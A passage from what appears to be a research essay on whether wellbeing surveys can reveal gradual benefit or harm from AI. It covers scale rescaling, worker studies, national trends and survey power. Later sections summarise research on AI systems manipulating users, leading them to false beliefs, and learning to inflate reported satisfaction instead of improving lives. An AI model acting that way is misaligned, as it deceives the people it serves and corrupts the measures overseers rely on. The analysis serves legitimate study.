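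Harrison then estimates how satisfied Germans would be on the early-1990s scale. Their recent average of 7.4 becomes about 11 if the average effect fell by 35%, which implies that the scale stretched by a factor of 1.54, but only 9.2 if the effect fell by 20%. The method could not detect a downward shift of about 4 points, which would cancel the whole gain in the larger estimate. Harrison therefore calls the correction a plausible upper bound on the bias from stretching.

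The same method could reveal some hidden losses. If life got worse and people lowered their idea of the best possible life, the scale would shrink and the same event would change scores by more points. But if they lowered their ideas of the best and worst possible lives equally, the effects of events would stay the same and the method would miss the loss. The test could also give a wrong result if AI made unemployment so common that it hurt each unemployed person less, because the smaller effect would look like a stretched scale.

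### Whether dissatisfied people still leave

People's behaviour is one check on their answers. Kaiser and Oswald (2022) found in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* that people who give low scores are more likely to leave their jobs, partners and neighbourhoods, and to go to hospital. The relationship was fairly close to a straight line.

Harrison used this relationship in a separate test, covering 1990 to 2022. Harrison reasoned that if people had become happier than their scores suggest, low scores should have become a weaker predictor of leaving a job, ending a relationship or going to hospital. But the link did not weaken, and it may have become slightly stronger. Harrison took this as evidence against rescaling, whereas the life events suggest that rescaling did happen.

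Critics pointed out that stretching could make the link stronger. Suppose the chance of divorce is 40% minus one percentage point for each point of felt satisfaction. If the scale stretches to twice its length, each reported point stands for two points of felt satisfaction, and so corresponds to a chance of divorce that is two percentage points lower.

Harrison replied that the result depends on the shape of the relationship. If it is close to a straight line, stretching the scale by a factor of 1.54 should have made the link between reported scores and leaving about 54% stronger, which is more than the slight increase Harrison found. If the chance of leaving is proportional to 1 / *h*, doubling the length of the scale halves the effect of each reported point. On a logarithmic curve, which lies between these cases, stretching does not change the link at all. So unless researchers know the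 shape of the curve, an unchanged link is compatible with any amount of stretching.

Harrison conceded that the result is only weak evidence against shifting and no evidence against stretching. Even the conclusion about shifting holds only if extra satisfaction has less effect on leaving among people who are already satisfied. If the relationship between satisfaction and leaving were a straight line, a shift would change how many people leave at each score, but not how much each point matters.

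Leaving has probably also become easier, since divorce carries less stigma and people change jobs more freely. This could weaken the link between satisfaction and leaving, as Harrison expected, because people would need less unhappiness to leave, or it could strengthen the link. In the logistic model, which researchers often use for yes-or-no outcomes, raising the typical chance of leaving from 5% to 10% nearly doubles the effect, in percentage points, of each point of satisfaction. People also leave for something better, so if the jobs and partners available to them improved along with their own, they might be as ready to leave at a given score as before, even if the scale had moved.

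An unchanged link could even be a sign of rescaling. In 1997 the psychologist Roger Millsap showed that if two groups really differ on average in what a test measures, but their scores predict behaviour in exactly the same way, the test is usually biased between them. So a stable link would suggest that the scale has moved, but only if Germans really are happier than in 1990.

### Rating other lives and grey circles

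A vignette is a short description of an imaginary person's life, which respondents rate on the same scale as their own. If two respondents give the same description different scores, researchers attribute the difference to how they use the scale and adjust the respondents' other answers accordingly. If people rated an identical description lower in 2020 than in 1990, that would suggest they had become stricter. Harrison reports that studies using vignettes usually find modest rescaling, but few long-running surveys include vignettes.

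The method assumes that everyone imagines the same life and judges it by the same standard as their own. Deaton has questioned both assumptions. Respondents may differ in how much they empathise with the imaginary person, and they may fill in missing details from their own lives.

Vignette ratings are also hard to compare across decades. Suppose a vignette describes a family in a small flat with no car. People in 2020 might rate that life lower than people in 1960 did, either because they grade more strictly or because they believe such a family would feel worse among richer neighbours. The first reason is rescaling and the second is the treadmill. Asking people to rate a character in a novel would not solve this problem, because readers' beliefs about how the character's circumstances feel can change even though the circumstances do not.

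Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, added calibration questions unrelated to wellbeing. They asked Americans recruited online to rate the darkness of a circle, the curviness of a line and the size of a region on an invented continent, each from 0 to 100. The survey also included nine vignettes. Benjamin and colleagues used these answers to estimate how high each person's scores tend to be (a shift) and how widely the person spreads them (a stretch).

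Among the 3,358 people who passed quality checks, those who gave higher scores to shapes also tended to report higher wellbeing. The correlation was only 0.12, compared with 0.39 for vignettes. The vignette figure may be higher because each person uses the scale in a similar way whenever they judge a life, or because people's own lives affect how they interpret the descriptions.

To test the correction for scale use, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to rate their height from 0 to 100 and also to give it in feet and inches. The correction raised the relationship between the two answers from 0.49 to 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. But it barely changed how life satisfaction varied with income, age and other characteristics. Kaiser (2026), commenting on the paper, calls this good news for the field if it holds broadly, but asks whether the results would be the same in other cultures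 and in traditional surveys.

People's use of the scale also changed somewhat over time. When many of the same people answered again, typically seven weeks later, about 55% of the variation in how high they scored things had persisted, as had nearly 90% of the variation in how widely they spread their scores. Following the same people over time therefore does not remove all differences in scale use. Benjamin and colleagues warn that a treatment could affect how people use the scale as well as how they feel, so experiments may not avoid the problem either.

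This method works only if people see the shapes in the same way and use the answer scale for their own lives as they do for shapes. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the variation in scale use is common to different kinds of question, so the correction misses a good deal. It could entirely miss the change that Prati and Senik propose, because someone whose idea of the best possible life has improved has no reason to see a grey circle differently. Questions about life satisfaction would come closer to capturing that change, but they would have to be vignettes and would have the same problems as other vignettes.

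### Daily feelings

Around 1998 Daniel Kahneman thought that rescaling might explain why circumstances seemed to matter so little. Kahneman (2008) recalls in *The sad tale of the aspiration treadmill* that the idea came from discussions with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, who was convinced that Californians were happier than most other people. Surveys showed that they were not especially satisfied. Kahneman thought that people used to a pleasant life might need more pleasure before they would call themselves satisfied.

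If so, circumstances such as income should affect people's feelings during the day more than their life satisfaction. Kahneman, the economist Alan Krueger and others asked large samples of women to reconstruct a day, episode by episode, and say how they had felt in each. In the first results, teachers in good and bad schools differed more in job satisfaction than in their feelings at work, but the researchers were so sure of their theory that they misread the data as confirming it. Income, marriage and education also affected daily feelings less than life satisfaction, and Kahneman gave up the idea.

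Harrison reports that Kahneman and Krueger concluded in 2006 that there was "scant evidence" for rescaling. Their argument assumes that people consistently use the scale for daily feelings and that circumstances affect feelings and satisfaction in similar ways. Kahneman's explanation of the results casts doubt on the second assumption. Married women spent less time alone but more time on tedious chores, and women with high incomes did more activities they enjoyed but also more work they disliked. Marriage or money could therefore make someone more satisfied with life without making an ordinary day more pleasant, whether or not they had started rating more strictly.

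These comparisons were also between different people, not between decades. Records of daily feelings over several decades would be a better test. Time-use research by Han and Kaiser (2021) seems to show that Americans' feelings have improved only very slightly since the 1980s. Such a small improvement is hard to reconcile with the large hidden rise in satisfaction that Prati and Senik calculated from recalled scores, unless people have also become stricter about what counts as feeling happy. The wartime rise in worry in Ukraine, however, fits rescaling.

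### What would have to stay fixed

| Method | What must stay the same | Evidence of rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Life events | How much each event affects people | Stretching in Germany, but in only three of five events |
| Leaving jobs and partners | How felt satisfaction affects behaviour | None, but stretching need not show |
| Vignettes | How people imagine the described life and judge it | Usually modest |
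| Shapes | How people see them, and how scoring them relates to scoring a life | Differences between people, but no long-run data |
| Daily feelings | How people score their feelings | Little in comparisons between people |

These methods give the most consistent results for comparisons between people. Benjamin and colleagues found that people use scales differently, but that correcting for this often changes little. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that uneven scales rarely reverse an effect, and Kaiser reached a similar conclusion using people's memories. These findings don't show whether average felt satisfaction has changed over several decades, because if everyone's use of the scale shifts in the same way, the trend can be distorted even when comparisons between people are unaffected.

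The German life events show why the long-run question is hard to answer. The measured effect of an event is its true effect divided by the factor by which the scale has stretched, and surveys capture only the result. A 35% fall in the measured effect could mean that the scale has stretched by 54% and events affect people as much as before. It could also mean that the scale has not moved and events affect people 35% less, or that their effects are 20% smaller and the scale has stretched by 23%. Researchers cannot choose between these explanations without a measure of felt satisfaction that does not depend on how people use a scale, and they do not have one.

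## Wellbeing data on AI so far

Surveys have not found a large effect of AI on life satisfaction, good or bad. The best data follow German workers for two decades but end in 2020, before people widely used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, code or images on request). Newer surveys cover generative AI, but they mostly compare people who use it with people who don't. In the United States, life ratings in Gallup's surveys have fallen since 2021, but nobody has shown how much AI contributed, if at all.

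### German workers up to 2020

Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella used the same German panel survey that supplied much of the evidence on unemployment and widowhood. They published two versions of their study, with different conclusions.

In the first study, a working paper titled *Artificial Intelligence and Workers’ Well-Being*, Giuntella, König and Stella (2023) used survey questions from 2020 about how often people worked with systems that process speech, images, text or other information. They counted an occupation as exposed to AI if the share of its workers who used such systems at least weekly was above the median. They assigned each person to the first occupation the survey had recorded, so that people who later changed jobs because of AI would not distort the comparison. They then compared how satisfaction changed in exposed and less exposed occupations after 2015, when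 German firms began to adopt AI faster. The sample was about 16,000 people who had started work before 2000.

Exposed workers' life satisfaction fell by 0.04 standard deviations relative to other workers', which is about 13% of the effect of unemployment in the same data. Their job satisfaction fell by 0.05. They also became more worried about their job security and finances, but their mental health was no worse.

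The published version, *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (2025), reports no sizeable harm to wellbeing and, if anything, better health. A column by Giuntella, Stella and König (2025) shows what changed.

| | 2023 paper | 2025, main measure | 2025, second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of exposure | AI use reported in 2020, averaged by occupation | Overlap between an occupation's tasks and AI patents | AI use reported in 2020 |
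| People included | Started work before 2000 | Started work before 2010 | Started work before 2010 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.04 standard deviations lower | No significant change | About 0.05 lower |
| Job satisfaction | 0.05 standard deviations lower | No significant change | About 0.05 lower |

The negative finding therefore did not disappear. It became a secondary result when the researchers chose a different main measure of exposure.

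The two measures probably classify different workers as exposed. In the 2023 paper, programmers, IT workers and other professionals were among the most exposed. By the patent measure, exposed workers' jobs became less physically demanding, which suggests many of them did manual or industrial work. AI may have made some jobs easier and others more worrying. Another explanation, from Giuntella and colleagues, is that workers' experience of AI matters more than whether it could in principle do their tasks.

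Workers exposed to AI by the patent measure also worked about half an hour less a week without losing income, yet they were no more satisfied with life. They may have adapted to the shorter week, but the gain was also too small to detect. Half an hour is little more than 1% of a full-time week, so the change is similar to a 1% rise in hourly pay. Even the Swedish lottery estimate, 0.5 points for a doubling of income, implies that such a rise would increase life satisfaction by only about 0.01 points.

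The comparison would also miss any worry about AI that affected exposed and unexposed workers equally. In the 2023 paper, anything else that made office work less pleasant after 2015 could look like an effect of AI.

Many "exposed" workers had little or no contact with AI. Only about 10% of German firms used it in 2021, but 62% of the 2023 sample counted as highly exposed. If a fifth of those workers used AI and it affected nobody else, users' life satisfaction would have fallen by 0.2 standard deviations rather than 0.04.

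If the 2023 result is right, surveys may be able to pick up some harms early. Exposed workers became less satisfied at a time when, according to other studies that Giuntella and colleagues cite, AI had not reduced employment or wages. Fear of losing their jobs may have lowered their satisfaction before any economic loss.

### Surveys of people who use AI at work

By 2026 far more people were using AI. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* (Bather, Cuevas and colleagues, 2026) analysed a March 2026 Census Bureau survey of 6,238 American workers. About 52% had used AI for their work, most often to search for information or technical help. Users rated their life satisfaction at 7.1 on average and non-users at 6.7.

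Users were also richer and better educated. About 42% had household incomes of $150,000 or more, compared with 17% of non-users. But the relationship remained after Bather and colleagues adjusted for income, education, occupation and working from home. Workers who used AI for more kinds of task were more satisfied, by 0.11 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation in the number of tasks.

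This does not show that AI made them more satisfied. Optimistic people may be quicker to try new tools, and ambitious employers may both encourage AI and treat staff well. Workers who use AI more than their colleagues may also be more satisfied because they feel they are getting ahead. People answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether satisfaction rises when people start using AI and then fades.

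After the adjustments, the same workers were also lonelier, and each standard deviation in the number of AI tasks went with a 13% higher share of people who felt lonely at least sometimes. Bather and colleagues suggest that people who ask an AI system for help have fewer casual conversations with coworkers. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on life satisfaction because there was no clear relationship before the adjustments. But if AI does make people lonelier while improving their lives in other ways, answers to the overall life satisfaction question will not show the loneliness.

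*AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) found that, in Finnish data from 2023, employees who used AI were about as satisfied with their jobs as those who did not. AI users were more engaged, meaning that they felt more enthusiastic and energetic at work, especially if AI was essential to what they did. However, only 9% of the 5,742 respondents used AI in their own work, and fewer than 2% said it was "totally true" that AI was essential to it, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

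Finns' fear that technology would replace them also stayed about the same between 2018 and 2023. Bryson and colleagues suggest that a strong safety net kept people calm. The steady level of fear is also consistent with people having become used to the threat or not yet taking it seriously.

Bryson and colleagues review several studies in which job satisfaction was highest at moderate levels of AI exposure and lower at high levels. Some of these studies use employee reviews from the website Glassdoor, and people who post reviews may not be typical. If the pattern is real, good results from the early years of adoption would not reliably predict what happens when AI does most of a job.

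AI's effect on wellbeing may depend largely on who gets the time it saves. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) surveyed a representative sample of Korean workers and found almost no relationship between the time they saved and increases in their output. Workers who saved time were more satisfied even when their output stayed the same, apparently because they had more leisure at work. But relatively few reported a clear improvement once the survey also accounted for whether AI had left them with more or less fulfilling tasks. If employers came to expect more output, this leisure could disappear, and satisfaction might then fall back even though workers had not adapted to the extra leisure.

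AI can also manage workers instead of helping them. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* studied more than 8,000 employees in the European Union and counted automated tracking and algorithmic work allocation as exposure to AI. Employees with more exposure had slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the American result, since someone may like a program that drafts emails but dislike one that times their breaks.

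Experiments would be better at separating cause from selection. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of an app with an AI wellbeing coach for American students. Its design distinguishes raising wellbeing from preventing a decline. If students' wellbeing normally falls during term, stable wellbeing among those with the app would be a benefit, which only a control group can reveal. Six weeks is still too short to test adaptation, since recipients' gains in the American cash trial lasted about a year before fading.

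### National trends in the AI years

National surveys are more up to date than most studies of workers, but they do not separate the effects of AI from those of other events. Gallup asks Americans to rate their lives now and in five years' time on the 0 to 10 ladder. It classes people as "thriving" if they rate their present life at least 7 and their future life at least 8 (Fortune, 2026). According to Gallup, the thriving share fell from a high of 59.2% in June 2021 to 48.0% in the last quarter of 2025. Only five of the 176 readings since 2008 were lower, all during the financial crisis or the first months of the pandemic.

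The share peaked 17 months before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so its release did not start the decline. Audacy reports that Gallup attributes the decline to inflation, continuing economic problems, the after-effects of the pandemic and, for 2025, the change of president. Politics strongly influences such answers. Brookings' *Historic polarization and historic lows in satisfaction with government* reports that 64% of Americans are satisfied with their quality of life, the lowest figure on record, with a gap of 46 percentage points between the parties.

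The thriving share also depends on how people expect their lives to go, so it can fall while life satisfaction stays the same. Someone who still rates their present life at 7 but lowers their forecast from 8 to 7 no longer counts as thriving, even though they are as satisfied as before. Over the past decade, Americans' optimism about the future has fallen almost twice as much as their ratings of their present lives. If hope had been keeping people content, as in Hirschman's tunnel, present ratings may fall further.

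American workers' ratings have followed a similar path, declining gradually since 2022, according to Fox Business' *More American workers are struggling than thriving for first time*. Part of this decline has little to do with AI. Gallup found that the thriving rate of federal employees, whose recent troubles have been largely political, fell by 12 points on average over the same period. Still, workers' adaptation has not hidden the whole decline.

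Results elsewhere are mixed. The 2026 World Happiness Report, an annual ranking of countries by their ladder scores, looked at young people and social media. Gallup, which supplies the data, found that people under 25 were happier in 2023–2025 than in 2006–2010 in 85 of 136 countries. But in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the average score of people under 25 fell by 0.86 points over about twenty years, a very large change for a national average.

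Social media is relevant here because AI systems choose much of what people see on it. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) concludes that heavy use appears to contribute to the fall in wellbeing among the young in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. But it also states that differences in how strongly social media use is linked to life evaluations do not account for the large drops in those regions. Comparison could be part of the mechanism, since users see many people who seem richer and more popular than their own friends.

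### Income, satisfaction and meaning

If AI makes countries much richer, whether people become more satisfied depends partly on whether the long-disputed Easterlin paradox holds. Betsey Stevenson, who wrote several critiques of the paradox with Justin Wolfers, applies their findings to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at intellectual work. Her paper *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* argues that AI-driven growth could raise life satisfaction a great deal if people share the gains widely.

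The argument depends on satisfaction rising with the logarithm of income. Suppose ten people earn $50,000 each, AI doubles their total income, and each doubling of a person's income adds 0.6 points to their satisfaction, as in Deaton's comparison of countries. If they share the gain equally, average satisfaction rises by 0.6 points. If one person receives the whole gain, that person's income rises to $550,000 and their satisfaction rises by about 2.1 points, but the average rises by only about 0.2.

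The first figure is probably too high, because the household studies suggest that doubling everyone's income adds only 0.04 to 0.3 points. Stevenson's point about sharing holds with either estimate.

The gains from AI may also take a long time to spread. Between 1760 and 1840, British output per head rose while real wages stagnated or barely grew. Stevenson warns that the early years of AI could be similar, with a few firms taking most of the gains. Satisfaction would then stay flat during rapid growth because most people had gained little, not because they had adapted.

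Even a shared gain need not make life feel more meaningful. Gallup asked people in 132 countries whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning, and more people said yes in poor countries than in rich ones. Stevenson cites research by Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener, who found that this difference disappears once they account for religion. Income therefore may not reduce meaning, but it does not seem to add to it either. In a Japanese government survey, people with higher incomes reported only slightly more *ikigai*, a sense of what makes life worth living. Volunteering and taking part in community life mattered much more.

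People who lost their jobs to AI but kept their incomes might therefore report the same life satisfaction and a weaker sense of purpose, so surveys would have to ask about both. A high score for meaning doesn't prove that someone has a good life, though. Oishi and Diener note that people can find meaning in terrible conditions, as Sen's contented poor might.

In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, economist Ioana Marinescu doubts that even the link between income and satisfaction is stable. Marinescu points out that American women became less satisfied over several decades in which their economic position improved. Satisfaction fell among both working mothers and mothers at home, which suggests to Marinescu that society had begun to expect women to succeed at work and in the family at once. AI could likewise change what people think they ought to achieve.

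Stevenson gives housework as an example. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners should have saved American women a lot of time, but families came to expect cleaner houses and more elaborate meals. In 1965 mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week, more than mothers and fathers together do now. Stevenson expects AI to have the same effect on office work at first, with employers demanding more work and more polished work before anyone gets more free time.

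### How quickly people take AI for granted

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks people adapt to AI very quickly. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that most people were already "pretty used to" it, and that once AI can write a beautiful paragraph, they ask when it will write a beautiful novel. "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes." The singularity is the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition, and table stakes are the minimum people expect.

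Altman means this to be reassuring, and adds, "Expectations will go up, but capabilities will go up equally quickly". But if the hedonic treadmill theory is right, people would then own better things and live longer but feel no more satisfied, unless the improvements also mattered to them regardless of what they expected.

Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025) similarly argue in *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI* that satisfaction with AI lags further and further behind its capabilities. In their account, users are excited at first, then get less from each improvement, then settle down, with an occasional revival when something new arrives. They describe satisfaction as following a logarithmic curve. But if this means the logarithm of capability, and capability keeps doubling at regular intervals, satisfaction should rise by the same amount each time. Explaining flat satisfaction therefore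 also requires users' standards to keep rising.

This paper is conceptual and concerns satisfaction with a product rather than with life. People can be bored by a chatbot that still saves them an hour a day, or delighted by one that barely changes their lives.

It is also unclear whether people have adapted to AI at all. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that people mostly ignore what the systems can do, apart from a few easy uses that they take for granted. If he is right, AI has not yet changed their circumstances much, and flat satisfaction needs no special explanation.

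The Leyden school's method could help tell these possibilities apart. Researchers could ask the same users every few months how capable an AI system would have to be for them to call it "sufficient" or "good", and record what they use AI for. If Altman is right, the capability they require should rise with each new model, as people's required incomes rose with their pay. If Mowshowitz is right, neither that requirement nor their uses of AI should change much. People whose standards had risen might also miss AI badly if they lost access to it, even though having it no longer made them more satisfied.

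## What wellbeing data can show about gradual AI failure

Suppose that by 2036 AI does a large share of a country's work, and people there are as satisfied with their lives, on average, as they were in 2026. Someone who fears gradual AI failure could argue that life has got worse and people have got used to it. They may be right, but they also have to allow that life may instead have got better and people have got used to that.

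### Adaptation can hide benefits as well as harms

If people's standards follow their circumstances, their answers to wellbeing surveys will barely change, whether AI slowly makes their lives better or worse. Stable answers therefore cannot favour either possibility. The same holds if people compare themselves with others whose lives are changing at the same rate, or if they interpret the answer scale differently as their lives change.

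A one-sided version of the argument is tempting because it lets people keep their conclusion whatever the result. A pessimist might treat a fall in satisfaction as evidence of harm, steady satisfaction as harm that people have got used to, and a rise as a sign that AI systems are manipulating people's answers. An optimist might treat a rise as evidence of benefit, steady satisfaction as benefit that people take for granted, and a fall as ingratitude.

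A pessimist can't consistently treat every possible result as evidence that AI is harmful. Under probability theory, a person's confidence in a claim today should equal the average of what their confidence would be after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. If a fall in satisfaction would make the pessimist more confident that AI is harmful, at least one other result has to make them less confident.

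A pessimist could already make this mistake with existing data, by citing the fall in Americans' life ratings since 2021 as an early sign of harm from AI while dismissing the finding that American workers who use AI are more satisfied than those who don't. There are equally good reasons to doubt that AI caused the national decline and that it made those workers more satisfied.

If people adapted more readily to losses than to gains, the pessimist could consistently treat the two differently. Most of the evidence on unemployment and poverty suggests that people adapt less readily to losses, although Ukraine's wartime scores suggest that survey answers can understate a large shared loss. The pessimist may also have reasons that don't depend on surveys, such as a theory of how governments behave once they no longer need their citizens' labour. Steady survey answers don't strengthen those reasons,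 and they do little to weaken them if people adapt strongly.

### An example with invented probabilities

How much a flat trend should change someone's mind depends on how strongly people adapt. Suppose someone thinks slow harm, no change and slow gain are equally likely before seeing any data (all the probabilities in this example are invented). After seeing a flat trend, they multiply each probability of one third by the chance of a flat trend if that hypothesis is true, then divide each result by the sum of all three.

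If people hardly adapt, the chance of a flat trend might be 0.2 under slow harm, 0.9 under no change and 0.2 under slow gain. The figure for no change is below 1 because something other than AI could move the average. Multiplying each figure by the prior probability of one third gives 0.067, 0.300 and 0.067, which sum to 0.433. The probability of slow harm given a flat trend is then 0.067 / 0.433, or about 15%.

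| Assumption about adaptation | Chance of a flat trend under harm, no change, gain | Probability of harm, no change, gain after a flat trend |
|---|---|---|
| Little adaptation | 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 | 15%, 69%, 15% |
| Strong adaptation to gains and losses | 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 32%, 36%, 32% |
| Strong adaptation to gains, weaker to losses | 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 | 23%, 41%, 36% |
| Strong adaptation to losses, little to gains | 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 | 42%, 47%, 11% |

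If people adapt little, a flat trend is good evidence that little has changed. If they adapt strongly to both gains and losses, it is nearly useless as evidence, because all three probabilities stay close to one third. If losses show up in the data more than gains do, as most studies of setbacks suggest, a flat trend is weak evidence against harm. Only the last row, where people adapt to losses much more readily than to gains, supports the one-sided pessimist.

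Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Someone who gave equal weight to the first three would put the probability of harm at 25%, no change at 45% and gain at 30%. A flat trend should also raise their weight on the second row, in which people adapt strongly, from 33% to 42%, because strong adaptation makes flat trends more common. A flat trend is therefore partly evidence about how people answer surveys rather than about AI.

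Strong adaptation makes a fall in satisfaction less likely, but a fall would still be evidence of slow harm from AI. Suppose the probability of such harm is 33%, and satisfaction has a 15% chance of falling if the harm is occurring and a 5% chance otherwise. A fall would then raise the probability of harm to 60%.

### Changes too small for a survey to detect

Surveys can miss a slow change even if nobody adapts to it. In Gallup's data, Oparina and colleagues find that life ratings rise by 0.4 points for each unit of log income. If incomes grow by 2% a year for ten years, and people get the full benefit, the average should rise by:

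0.4 × 10 × ln(1.02) ≈ 0.08 points

Within rich countries as a group, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.94 points. If Americans' ratings vary by the same amount, the difference between two random samples of 1,000 Americans has a standard error of:

1.94 × √(2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.087 points

The expected change is smaller than the typical sampling error. A researcher comparing the two surveys would have about a 15% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 9,400 people in each survey. If only 45 to 13% of the benefit remains when everyone gets richer, as the household studies suggest, each survey would need about 46,000 to 560,000 people.

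Losses are just as hard to see. Two surveys of 1,000 people would reliably detect a loss of about 0.24 points, which corresponds to a fall in income of about 45%. A country could therefore become much poorer before this comparison was likely to show it, unless people also lost their jobs, health or security as a result.

Sampling error alone can make a flat trend as uninformative as strong adaptation does. If "flat" means that the difference is not statistically significant, the chance of a flat result is about 85% under slow harm, 95% under no change and 85% under slow gain. If the three possibilities start out equally likely, their probabilities after a flat result are again 32%, 36% and 32%.

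Annual surveys would help a little. With eleven surveys of 1,000 people each, the standard error of the ten-year change falls to about 0.06 points, and the chance of detecting the trend rises to about 27%. But satisfaction also changes from year to year for reasons such as recessions and elections.

Larger samples don't remove this kind of variation. If real events typically moved the national average 0.1 points away from its trend each year, the standard error of the ten-year change would be about 0.095 points even if every adult answered every survey. Researchers would do better to compare groups that experienced the same recessions and elections but had different amounts of contact with AI.

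### Losing control without becoming less satisfied

A perfect measure of felt satisfaction could still miss even a permanent loss of human control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of meaningful influence that people have no realistic way to reverse. People could be disempowered in this sense and still be prosperous and satisfied.

Satisfaction may fall only when people need the control they have lost. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano imagines leaders who still have formal authority but discover that automated institutions ignore their orders. Until they gave an order that was ignored, they might notice nothing wrong. If the chance of a flat satisfaction trend were 0.9 whether or not people had lost control, a flat trend would not be evidence either way.

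Conversations with AI systems provide some evidence that people can like what weakens their control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where the two lead authors work. It defined people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they believed false things, made value judgements that were not truly their own, or acted against their values. The researchers usually could not see what people did afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for these outcomes. For each of the three, fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential.

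In a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. So did conversations in which users had actually come to believe something false. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the AI's words or accepted its value judgements in ways that went against their own values, and many of these users expressed regret. People seem to have marked the AI down only when they recognised the harm.

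These ratings come from people who chose to give feedback on a single conversation, so they don't directly measure life satisfaction. Some users may also have wanted to defer to the AI for good reasons. Still, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment that points in the same direction. People who talked to manipulative AI agents came to rate harmful options higher and the best options lower, yet they rated those agents about as well as other participants rated a non-manipulative agent.

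Researchers could instead try to measure control directly. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for a person who takes advice from an AI system:

*Dis*<sub>t</sub> = *V*<sub>alone</sub> − E[*V*<sub>t</sub>]

*V*<sub>alone</sub> is the value of what the person could have achieved without the AI. E[*V*<sub>t</sub>] is the expected value of how things go from time *t* onwards, given how the person has responded to the AI's advice. The index measures both by the values the person started with, so it would still record the loss if they later lowered their hopes. However, nobody can observe what someone would have achieved alone. The paper also defers the case in which the relationship with the AI changes the person's values.

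The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that figures on AI adoption don't separate uses that give people more control from uses that give them less. If everyone uses AI to write code, for example, programmers may be able to do more of what they want. The post's more practical suggestions are to ask people how much control they have, test whether they can predict what a system will do, and check whether the people who approve AI decisions really examine them. Researchers could do this last check by sending reviewers decisions they should reject and counting how many they approve.

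This last test doesn't depend on how people feel or how they use an answer scale. But a reply to the post points out that the test would miss failures in which an institution ignores a problem its reviewers have correctly identified, for instance because it fears legal liability.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people would lose control so quietly. Jedlička objects that two accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes the risks worse, and leave out people who notice what is happening, organise and resist. If that objection is right, a loss of control should show up in protests, elections and laws, perhaps long before it affects life satisfaction. But people can resist a loss of control only if they notice it, and Sharma and colleagues' ratings suggest that they don't always.

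### When satisfaction becomes a target

Governments already use life satisfaction to guide policy. Prati and Senik report that 85% of OECD countries with a national wellbeing framework include life satisfaction in it, and that British guidance encourages officials to assess the costs and benefits of policies by their effect on life satisfaction. If AI systems learn to raise the life satisfaction people report, those reports will no longer be independent evidence of how well the systems serve people.

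Companies commonly train AI systems on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) points out that companies usually collect these judgements after a single interaction, which is when AI that seeks a relationship with the user is most appealing. Training on such judgements may favour immediate gratification over longer-term wellbeing.

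In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should offer an optional mode that aims at long-term wellbeing instead. It would be judged by outcomes such as less regret, better relationships and progress towards the user's goals. Established psychological questionnaires, which they call "useful optimization targets", can measure some of these outcomes. Users could choose whether the system simply carried out requests, worked through problems with them or challenged them, and they could overrule it.

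Training AI systems on wellbeing questionnaire scores would probably be better than training them for immediate approval, since flattery that pleases someone today may leave them with regrets next month. Anderson and colleagues also count accurate beliefs as part of wellbeing, so their target is broader than satisfaction. But a system could still raise the scores by lowering people's hopes or encouraging them to grade their lives more leniently.

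*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far an AI system may shift what people want or believe, to reduce the risk of manipulation. A system cannot observe a person's true wellbeing, so it has to estimate it from what the person does and says. Because its own actions can change the person's preferences and beliefs, a system that simply maximises its estimate risks manipulating them. The limits would also help keep survey answers meaningful, if developers could enforce them.

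Training for approval doesn't inevitably make AI more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that predicts which responses people prefer, using 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. When they used it to choose the best of up to 32 responses, the share of disempowering answers changed little, so the model also gave little protection against them.

People can also fix a bad target. *What failure looks like* describes how a police force might raise people's reported sense of security by hiding information about its failures. Christiano expects people to correct such problems at first.

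If AI systems aim to raise reported satisfaction, a rise could mean either that life has improved or that the systems have learnt to influence the answers. A pessimist who always chose the second explanation would be repeating the one-sided argument. To avoid this, pessimists could say in advance what pattern would suggest manipulation, such as scores on the targeted questions rising while sleep, hospital admissions and friends' assessments did not improve. This check works only if developers keep some measures out of their systems' targets.

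### Survey designs that remain informative

A flat national average is weak evidence about whether people's circumstances are getting better or worse, but other kinds of wellbeing data can help distinguish the two. The table shows what each kind should look like if circumstances are slowly worsening, unchanged or slowly improving while the average stays flat.

| Evidence | Hidden harm | No change | Hidden gain |
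|---|---|---|---|
| National average | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Recalled score for five years ago, corrected for memory error | Above the present score | Same as the present score | Below the present score |
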